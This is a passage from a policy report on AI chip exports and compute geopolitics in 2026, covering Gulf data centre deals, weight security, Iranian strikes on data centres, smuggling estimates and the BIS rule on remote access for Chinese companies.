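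Multiplying ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's American share of 72% gives 14.4 million in the United States in the spring of 2026. A GB300 counts as about two and a half H100s.

| | Qatar's order | Full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 chips | 300,000 | 2.5 million |
| Power | 600 MW | 5,000 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 750,000 | 6.25 million |
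| Share of American compute in spring 2026 | about 5% | about 43% |
| Share at the end of 2028, if American compute grows 2.5 times a year | about 0.4% | about 4% |

The last row assumes that American compute keeps growing as fast as quarterly chip sales do now. If it only doubles each year, Qatar's share would be 0.8%. Qatar will also get newer chips than the GB300, which might triple its share. A reasonable guess for the end of 2028 is therefore between 0.5% and a little over 2%.

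Such a small share weakens both sides of the argument about power, because sending the chips to Qatar takes little from American developers and building there does little to relieve a shortage of American sites. The small share also limits the leverage that Qatar can gain as a host and the harm that Iran could do to the American economy by bombing the data centres. The figures for the Abu Dhabi campus show how quickly this could change if the Gulf states built their planned data centres faster than the United States built its own.

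The risks of theft and surveillance hardly depend on the share, because a thief needs only one copy of a model and a security service can do a lot of surveillance with a few dozen chips.

### Trump's threat to tax overseas data centres

On 20 November 2026, President Trump took up the objection about moving compute abroad and threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said that China would otherwise take all of the data centres, and that his administration would stop a proposed one in Finland. He also said he had not yet told his own staff about the idea.

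Three days later, the Commerce Department announced the agreement with Qatar, which sets aside 200,000 chips for data centres that American companies operate there. Unless the tax exempted these projects, the government would be both authorising and penalising them.

Trump's threat against overseas data centres will be hard to carry out. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out that only Congress can impose taxes, and Democrats won both houses in November. It adds that American cloud companies would lose markets where governments require data to stay inside their territory, and that data centres far from their users respond more slowly.

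Speed is the weaker of those two objections for AI. Qatar is about 11,000 kilometres from Virginia, and a signal in optical fibre takes a little over a tenth of a second to make the round trip. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would barely notice the delay, although it might make a voice assistant or a robot work less well.

A tax would also fall on the wrong companies, because it would discourage Amazon or Microsoft from building in the Gulf while G42, QAI and Humain could still buy the chips and take the customers. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* describes how the threat could speed up home-grown AI development in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The United States might export the same number of chips but have fewer of them under American management, even though the policy is meant to keep data centres away from China. A tax on the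 exported chips would match the complaint better, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### Who depends on whom

American chips are supposed to give Washington leverage over the countries that buy them. In the UAE, most of the software running on the chips is American too. Buying from AMD or Qualcomm would not free an Emirati company from this leverage, because their chips need the same US approvals as Nvidia's. Park told EnterpriseAM that Saudi Arabia's licence "may be ephemeral" and that Washington can revoke it for a particular product or user.

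The host governments also have leverage over the United States. Once the chips are delivered, they sit on land that the host controls. The United States also relies on military bases in the region, above all Al Udeid in Qatar, its largest in the Middle East. Gulf funds have invested in the leading American AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026 and has also backed OpenAI and xAI. The UAE's direct investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion, according to a Federal Register notice quoted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

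The Gulf's investments give it less control than their size suggests. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October, lists no Gulf investor with a stake of at least 5%, the threshold for disclosure. A small shareholder can refuse to join the next funding round, but it can't take back money the company has already spent. Some of the Gulf's own assets are also under American jurisdiction. Core42 is expanding a site in New York to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis.

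Each side's leverage comes mainly from what it has yet to deliver. Washington can withhold the next generation of chips, and Abu Dhabi can withhold its next investment. This favours Washington as long as chips improve quickly, because a cluster without new ones falls behind in a few years. It would favour the Gulf if American developers ran out of other investors, or came to depend on Gulf sites for much of their capacity. Qatar's order is much too small to create that dependence, but the full Abu Dhabi campus might be large enough.

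Washington's leverage also depends on its willingness to use it. Soliman sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf, and before the November elections he thought a complete reversal of policy unlikely even if Democrats won. Cutting off the UAE would strand American companies that had built there, and they would lobby against it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model assumes that the threat to withdraw an input is credible, but each new American data centre in the Gulf makes that threat slightly less credible.

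### Protecting model weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are the most valuable thing in many AI data centres. Anyone who copies them gets the result of the training run without paying for it. The approvals for the Gulf are meant to prevent this through American operators, limits on physical and remote access, and checks on customers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, is the standard analysis of this risk. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. It recommends keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them, watching for disloyal insiders and using hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the chips work on them. A Gulf data centre that serves a leading model needs its own copy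 of the weights, which goes against the first recommendation. It also adds new staff and a government with physical power over the building.

The size of a model's weights gives some protection against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could send that over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. If the operator allowed only one megabit per second to leave the machines that hold the weights, it would take about three months, and somebody might well notice. The limit can't be zero, because the machines have to send answers to customers. It also doesn't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a disk.

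American management protects a data centre against insiders less than it might appear to. In 2022 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia after he had looked up information about the government's critics while working for Twitter, an American company, in California. An American operator in Riyadh or Doha would have to hire people who live under the government it is guarding against, and who may have family there.

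Jesse Marks, who runs the advisory firm Rihla, told EnterpriseAM that governments hesitate to keep their records in other countries because whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. Yasir Atalan of CSIS, a Washington research institute, similarly said that non-sensitive data already moves abroad through the cloud, "but not the government data". American developers have the same reasons to be cautious about where they keep their newest model weights.

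Enforcement depends on inspections as well as contracts. In 2023, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, a Washington research institute, proposed a registry of AI chips and random checks on them. The sample can be small. If 1% of the 100,000 chips at a site have disappeared, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But counting chips can't show who is using them over a network. BIS relies on the operator's customer records to identify those users.

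Before Huang returned, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts after Huang's resignation, probably with more attention to compliance and to checks on how customers use the chips. The UAE was also among nine American partners that pledged in November to safeguard sensitive AI technology, according to The National. Neither Nvidia's compliance efforts nor the UAE's pledge replaces a binding rule. Because BIS has repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on advanced model weights, much depends on the unpublished terms of each agreement and on what developers choose to send.

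Developers can limit the danger fairly well by keeping their newest models at home, accepting an extra tenth of a second of delay for Gulf customers, and running only older or less capable models in the region. This would mainly disadvantage the Gulf governments, which want their data centres to be more than secondary sites for local customers.

### Attacks on the data centres

Before 2026, the risk of a military attack on a commercial data centre was largely hypothetical. In early March, days after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon moved work to other regions. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon told customers in September that it could not recover some data. The loss affected customers who had stored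 their data only in Bahrain or in one part of the UAE network, according to *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE* (Kanchwala).

Amazon divides each cloud region into zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power failure should affect only one zone. The strikes damaged two zones in the UAE. This separation gives much less protection against an enemy who deliberately attacks several sites, so a customer in the Gulf needs a copy of its data in another country. That is easy for a company with worldwide operations but hard for a government that wants its records under its own laws. Estonia solved the problem by keeping copies of core databases in Luxembourg, in a data centre that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet.

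Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck the Bahrain site because it helped provide intelligence to the American military. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington is partly to blame because it made hosting data centres a test of loyalty and then used them for military purposes. The article appeared in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine of the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint. Even if the Guards' claim is false, an attacker that regards American cloud companies as part of the American armed forces will aim at them. Using American operators to protect model weights therefore makes the data centres a more obvious target.

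Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, renewed the threats in an interview that CNN published on 29 November. He said that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking American-linked data centres if the United States resumed its strikes (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). About six analysts told CNN that large and sustained attacks would seriously hurt the Gulf economies but spare the American one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*. The figures for Qatar's order support them. A fire at a data centre in Doha might lower share prices for a while, but it wouldn't make the American economy collapse, because 95% or more of that economy's AI compute is elsewhere.

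Rezaei's threat can work even if he is wrong about the economy. A president considering new strikes on Iran now has to weigh the possible loss of American companies' buildings, and that potential loss grows as the companies build more. Gulf data centres can therefore give Iran some leverage over Washington, a disadvantage that neither the exporters nor the hosts bear directly.

*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to six people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters, the government was revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt campus and moving towards dispersed, hardened sites. Companies can spread the work of answering customers' requests over many buildings, but training is harder to disperse because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly and work best close together. The safer design may therefore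 be less useful for training the largest models.

Protection adds to the cost, though perhaps not enough to stop construction. Advanced security can take up to 5% of a data centre's building costs, according to consultants cited by EnterpriseAM, but the measures they describe include fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers, which don't stop drones. The chips are the larger financial risk. QAI's 100,000 chips would cost $6.7 billion at $67,000 each, the lowest price consistent with the Commerce Department's valuation of the Qatari exports. If they stay useful for five years, they lose about $1.3 billion of value a year. A 5% annual chance of losing the whole site, a figure chosen for illustration, would increase that loss by about $335 million, or a quarter, in the first year. An investor with cheap electricity and the backing of a patient government might accept the extra cost. Soliman thinks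 so, and cites Ukraine as a country that has kept building computing infrastructure while under attack.

### Surveillance and political control

Human rights advocates also object that AI would make it easier for the Gulf states, which are monarchies that imprison critics, to watch their populations. Even perfect security for the weights and the buildings would not address this concern. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO. An Emirati court later sentenced him to ten years in prison over his posts online. In 2021 a group of news organisations reported that the UAE and Saudi Arabia were among the governments using Pegasus against journalists and activists. The UAE's foreign ministry called the allegations "categorically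 false", and a Saudi official said that the kingdom's policies did not permit such practices.

Refusing a large data centre would do little to prevent this kind of surveillance. Suppose a security service wants a model with 8 billion parameters to read a billion messages a day, at 50 tokens each. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^20 operations. An H100 working at the speed assumed earlier does about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day, so 23 chips would be enough. Any government that can buy a few servers could do this, using Chinese chips if necessary.

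Large data centres matter more for the computing that Gulf companies can sell abroad. G42 offers "sovereign" computing to governments across the Middle East and Africa, some of which have worse human rights records than the UAE. American officials could attach conditions on political use to a chip licence, but approved buyers in the UAE no longer need one. BIS can still act under its separate controls on particular uses and users once it learns of a problem.

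### Facts and values

Officials could settle several of these disputes with information they have or could demand. Nvidia's order book and the waiting lists for grid connections would show whether American developers are shorter of chips or of power. Huawei's foreign deliveries would show whether the Gulf has an alternative to American chips. BIS knows the security terms that outsiders can't judge, and it could publish inspection results without revealing the details. The chance that a Gulf data centre survives another war is harder to know, but air defence records and insurance prices offer a starting point.

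People who agreed on all of those figures could still disagree about building data centres in the Gulf. Some would refuse to supply computing to governments that jail their critics, even if refusing changed nothing, while others would supply it in return for military help against Iran. Trump's wish to keep data centre jobs in the United States is also partly a preference about who should benefit. American voters have asked for fewer data centres near their homes while demand for computing keeps growing. If companies build in Abu Dhabi or Doha instead, the burden of living near data centres shifts to people who had no vote on the matter and who live within range of Iranian drones.

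## Diversion: smuggled chips and rented computing

Banning chip sales to China raises prices there above those in neighbouring countries, because Chinese developers still want the chips and fewer sellers can legally serve them. The higher prices give people elsewhere a reason to supply China. Until November 2026, buyers in Malaysia or Singapore could in practice import the same chips without a US licence. They could then resell the chips to Chinese buyers, which broke US law, or keep them and rent out the computing power to Chinese companies over a network, which appeared to be legal.

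Smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a smuggler loses the whole purchase price whenever officials seize a shipment. The trade then breaks even when

share seized = 1 − (purchase price ÷ resale price)

Officials would have to seize a third of all shipments to remove the profit at the lower resale price, and half at the higher one. Some margins are thinner. One broker on Epoch's list handled chips that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, so seizing 22% would have been enough. The formula leaves out fees and the fear of prison. Prison is probably a stronger deterrent than seizure, because few customs services open close to a fifth of the crates that cross a border.

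Smuggling and renting both add to L, the share of compute that leaks to the rival, but investigators need different evidence for each. If a company's chips have been smuggled away, it can't show an inspector all the chips it bought. Rented chips stay in the data centre, so only its customer records show who used them.

### Estimates of smuggling

For an early estimate, the research institute CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for whole servers and 400 for single cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled over all of 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000.

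In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated the size of this trade in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that, according to indictments and news reports, went missing in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that investigators had noticed only about a quarter of the trade, and discounted for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, which gave 530,000. For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. After adding an allowance for sales that bypass dealers, it got 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave the figure of 660,000 mentioned earlier, or about a third of China's total compute.

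| H100-equivalents smuggled | Earlier estimates (90% range) | Epoch AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took its method for counting dealers from CNAS. Most of the gap between ChinaTalk and Epoch comes from the type of chip. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster than an H100. Epoch's estimate depends even more on its assumption that investigators notice a quarter of the trade, which it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud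 because it had no closer comparison.

Customs records give a more independent check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of these chips, so Chinese importers have less reason than exporters to hide them. At the prices in the largest American prosecution, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may be innocent, since customs services often value or classify the same goods differently. Even so, the records make it hard to believe that smuggling is small.

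### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

Under the Trump administration, US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. One man arrested in California faces up to 20 years in prison over chips worth more than $300 million.

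In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they trace $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025. They also claim that the intermediary could not have stored or used what it was ordering. Defendants have admitted to much smaller amounts. For example, a plea deal in the case of a company named Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s.

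Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the other very large case on Epoch's list. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 missing chips, mostly Blackwells, are equivalent to 111,000 H100s, or almost two-fifths of all the compute in Epoch's list of allegations. They could have been in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

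The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 officials asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents then inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over and opened a criminal investigation. Singapore has been running its own inquiry since February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws and that Huang left in August 2025.

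The "no sell" list may not have stopped Megaspeed from getting chips. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had permitted it to ship to Megaspeed. If both accounts are right, one part of the department was approving sales to a company that another part was investigating.

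### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

In November 2026 a small research group offered a new kind of evidence, found in the Chinese models themselves. Before training starts, a program fills the model with random numbers generated from a starting number, or seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so a chip with 148 cores puts the same random values in different places from a chip with 132. Training changes nearly all of these values, but a few stay the same, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. If a developer publishes the model, anyone can compare the unchanged values with the pattern each type of chip would produce.

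Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue, reports Blackwell patterns in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026. Earlier models from these companies match the older Hopper chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) describes how DePue's team ran the process for one DeepSeek model on a B300 and exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers. An H100 reproduced none of them. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

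That is strong evidence that these models started on Blackwell chips. A developer could have switched to other hardware after the first step but had little reason to. AMD's MI300X can produce a similar pattern if specially configured, but the team ruled this out for one model and thinks it very unlikely for the other five. Exporting the MI300X to China also requires a licence.

The study can't show where the chips were or who owned them, because DeepSeek's training would have left the same traces on smuggled chips in China as on rented ones in Malaysia. Press reports point to smuggling. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) repeats a claim from unnamed sources that the company used Blackwells smuggled into China through countries that permitted their sale.

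The study also provides little evidence of the total volume of diversion. It estimates that the five main training runs used between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwells in total, while the Russian account of the study gives 12,000. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that the researchers have revised their report and are not confident in their chip counts. At two and a half H100s per Blackwell, the published range is roughly 17,000 to 23,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4% of Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips and about 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate of rented ones. A few thousand Blackwells were apparently enough to train some of China's best models, so a policy that stopped 90% of diversion could still leave enough computing for several such runs.

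### Why renting seemed lawful

Export rules apply to goods, software and technology sent to a buyer. A company that rents out computing sends none of these, so BIS had earlier advised that the service fell outside its regulations. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. But it did not expressly say whether this covered a Chinese company that only rented the chips, according to another article in National Law Review (2026). BIS's support for the proposed Remote Access Security Act also suggested that the agency did not think it already had power over rented computing. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, according to WilmerHale.

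As the trade grew, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became top-ten importers of AI chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the world had about 9 million H100-equivalents available to rent at the end of 2025. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese companies rent about one million, they use about a ninth of that market. The Wall Street Journal has reported on one Malaysian project for ByteDance with about 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing more than $2.5 billion.

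Renting chips is in one respect less dangerous to the United States than smuggling them, because the chips stay abroad, where the United States can still enforce orders against the company that owns them. When the lease ends, the Chinese customer keeps only the model it trained. But the model may matter most, and the customer can copy it to China in a few hours.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

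The Bureau of Industry and Security said its new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The licence requirement depends on the threshold described earlier, 12 million TPP of computing for restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

The threshold equals only 334 B200 or 223 B300 Blackwell chips, according to National Law Review. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much compute each year without a licence. The new threshold is also fixed, so it will cover fewer chips with each more powerful generation.

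An operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers over several buildings, because BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centers". These are sites that share resources and workloads, even if their only link is digital. Most large cloud companies connect their sites this way, and Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

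A supplier has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers to show that it did not know of a restricted use. These checks must cover direct and indirect Chinese ownership, so that a Chinese company can't rent through a spin-off. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, BIS presumes the supplier knew. The rule also covers customers who use the chips to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A Singaporean firm with no Chinese owners could therefore bring a data centre under the rule by training a model for a client in Beijing.

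The deadline for data centres that were already over the threshold is 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Those that keep their Chinese customers without a licence risk "future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition this licence would lift. The main penalty for missing the deadline may therefore be the loss of future chips, which is still serious for a company that depends on buying the next generation.

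BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show a user, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. The system must do nothing else and may not generate new content. The exemption covers a large and fairly harmless part of what companies such as ByteDance do with their chips. But the same chips could train a language model at night, and BIS would depend on the operator to detect and report it.

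The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips were never exported. A Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H200s in Johor without a licence could still rent them in Virginia, at least under this rule.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable and can add other countries to the list. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent don't need this licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the chips and their users. The data-centre threshold still applies to these buyers, as it has no exception for American operators.

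BIS has also threatened to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or to put them in a less favourable export category, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the rule in its original form on 3 December.

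### A data centre with 760 Chinese-rented chips

Suppose an operator in Japan owns 3,000 H200s. It rents 600 to a Chinese games company and 160 to a Singaporean start-up whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation is

(600 + 160) × 15,832 = 12.03 million TPP

The games company alone would use 9.5 million, well under the limit. Adding the start-up puts the operator over, and only the ownership checks would reveal that the start-up counts toward the limit.

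Crossing the limit affects the whole data centre. If the operator orders 500 new chips for a Japanese hospital, the supplier needs a licence for those too, because it knows they are going to a data centre over the limit. Moving 200 of the Chinese customers' chips to a linked site in Osaka would not remove this requirement. The exemption for recommender systems might not remove it either, even if the start-up used its chips only to rank products. WilmerHale describes the exemption as applying when the data centre provides computing only for recommender systems, and the games company uses its chips for other things.

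The simplest solution is to stop renting out three chips. The remaining 757 H200s provide 11.98 million TPP, and at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the operator gives up about $53,000 a year. But if it later replaces them with the same number of B300s, it will provide about 41 million TPP and need a licence.

An operator this close to the threshold will probably comply, because compliance costs little. But the ByteDance project in Malaysia has about a hundred times as much compute as the threshold allows. To keep one million H100-equivalents without licences, Chinese companies would have to divide them among about 1,320 unlinked data centres. They could serve customers from these sites, at some expense, but they could not combine the chips for a large training run. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express.

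### Whether renting was already illegal

BIS also claims that many earlier rentals broke the law. It interprets the October 2023 restriction as already applying when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it has told companies that violated the restriction to report themselves. Under this interpretation, the restriction would not cover the Japanese operator, whose Chinese customers use only a quarter of its chips, but it would cover a data centre built mainly for one Chinese company.

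BIS has a reasonable argument from the text. Its earlier advice was about the company that provides the computing service, while the 2023 restriction applies to whoever ships the chips. If a supplier sent 10,000 chips to a data center knowing that a Chinese company would use all its capacity, the supplier could fairly be said to have shipped them "for" that company.

The argument about fair warning is stronger. BIS let a multibillion-dollar trade grow for three years without stating this interpretation, and its support for a new law implied that the existing one fell short. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims "contestable", and National Law Review describes the announcement as a retroactive ban that will surprise many companies in Asia. The claim may be more useful to BIS as a threat than as a basis for prosecutions, since an operator that fears punishment for its past leases has an extra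 reason to apply for a licence before February. Such a company would find it hard to decide whether to report itself, because it would be admitting to something that a court might well find legal.

### Approved buyers in the Gulf

The rule very probably binds the UAE's approved buyers, because they remain subject to BIS's controls on particular uses, and the data-centre threshold is one of these. The threshold applies to every foreign destination, and BIS has allowed no licence exceptions to it. Holland & Knight link the exception for preapproved recipients to the UAE's country licence requirement, which is separate from the threshold. BIS has not directly said whether the rule binds these buyers, but it could settle the question with a sentence in the final rule.

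On this reading, G42 can't provide Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of 757 H100s without a licence, however many chips it imports. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to Saudi Arabia and Qatar anyway, so BIS can include limits on Chinese customers in that licence.

### Inspections

If the rule works, Chinese companies will lose much of their legal supply and offer more for smuggled chips. BIS will then have to watch the hardware more closely as well as the customers.

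Inspectors can compare a company's imports with the chips on its site, which is how the discrepancy at Megaspeed came to light. But chips can be moved after an inspection. The chips DeepSeek reportedly used had passed an inspection abroad before they went to China. In another case on Epoch's list, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent its own staff to check the installation, yet investigators believe the chips were diverted anyway. Inspectors therefore have to return without warning, which requires staff and the host government's permission.

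Electricity records would provide an inexpensive additional check. Fifty thousand missing Blackwells would use about 100 megawatts if they were running, at two kilowatts each. If a data centre claims to operate them but draws much less power, the chips may be elsewhere, although they could also be idle or waiting for installation. Malaysia's new disclosure requirement would make this comparison possible.

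Data centre operators object that inspections expose their customers' business and interrupt their work. Host governments may dislike having American officials on their territory. The shortage of inspectors is a more serious problem than either of these, but random sampling reduces it considerably.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

A chip could also report roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key built into its circuits, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

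maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may have a poor connection. The check is therefore good at clearing honest owners, but it only suggests which of the others to inspect.

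The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require this kind of check on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it. The direct costs look small next to a Blackwell's price of about $70,000. They are mostly for software and a network of servers near the main data-centre regions, since Nvidia's recent chips already have keys that prove their identity.

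Nvidia's main objection has been that hidden controls in a chip would give hackers a way in. That is a good argument against a remote off switch, which some American politicians have also proposed, but a weaker one against a signed reply to a timing test, which doesn't give anyone the power to stop the chip. Any new function still adds some risk of error.

A more serious problem with tracking is that it can make buyers distrust the chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor". Nvidia denied it, but the suspicion gave Beijing another reason to favour Huawei. Gulf governments that want control over their own computing may react similarly, especially if a Chinese supplier can promise chips without tracking.

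The bill would also do little about chips that have already left. Owners of older chips would have to install the software themselves, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. Even on new chips, a location check can't detect renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner says it is.

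## Chinese substitutes for American chips

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has prospered under American export controls. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, and its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Customers in China accounted for 90.8% of sales. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, attributes SMIC's captive market for AI chips to US sanctions.

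People who think the controls defeat themselves often cite results like these. They argue that a ban on American chips removes the strongest competitor from the Chinese market, so Chinese chipmakers earn more, spend some of it on research, and learn from customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a virtuous cycle and notes that SMIC spent $258.4 million on research and development in that quarter. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer of ASML, similarly argues that tighter limits on chipmaking machines would speed up Chinese development of rival machines. Both arguments may be right, but the Chinese state and ASML have an obvious interest in looser controls.

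Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the export controls of October 2022, as defenders of the controls usually point out. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a target of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Huawei first released the software for its Ascend AI chips in 2018. Industry observers quoted in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, call substitution irreversible whether the United States tightens its controls or relaxes them. If they are right, selling more chips to China would not stop substitution, which weakens the argument for selling.

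The extra research money looks fairly modest next to what Huawei already spends. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The company spends about a fifth of its revenue on research, so even if the controls caused the whole increase, they would add about $900 million a year to a research budget that was already around $25 billion in 2024. The experience Huawei gains from demanding customers may help it more than the money.

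Controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese substitutes, while controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit their supply. When supply can't grow, more demand mainly raises prices. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chipmakers raised their prices by 20% to 50% in 2026 as memory costs held back production, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

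### How Beijing directs demand

Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, and Beijing has used this power to keep out most H200s. It has more direct control over projects that it pays for. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove any foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete. The Financial Times reported the same month that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The lower bills make up for the extra electricity these chips use to do the same work.

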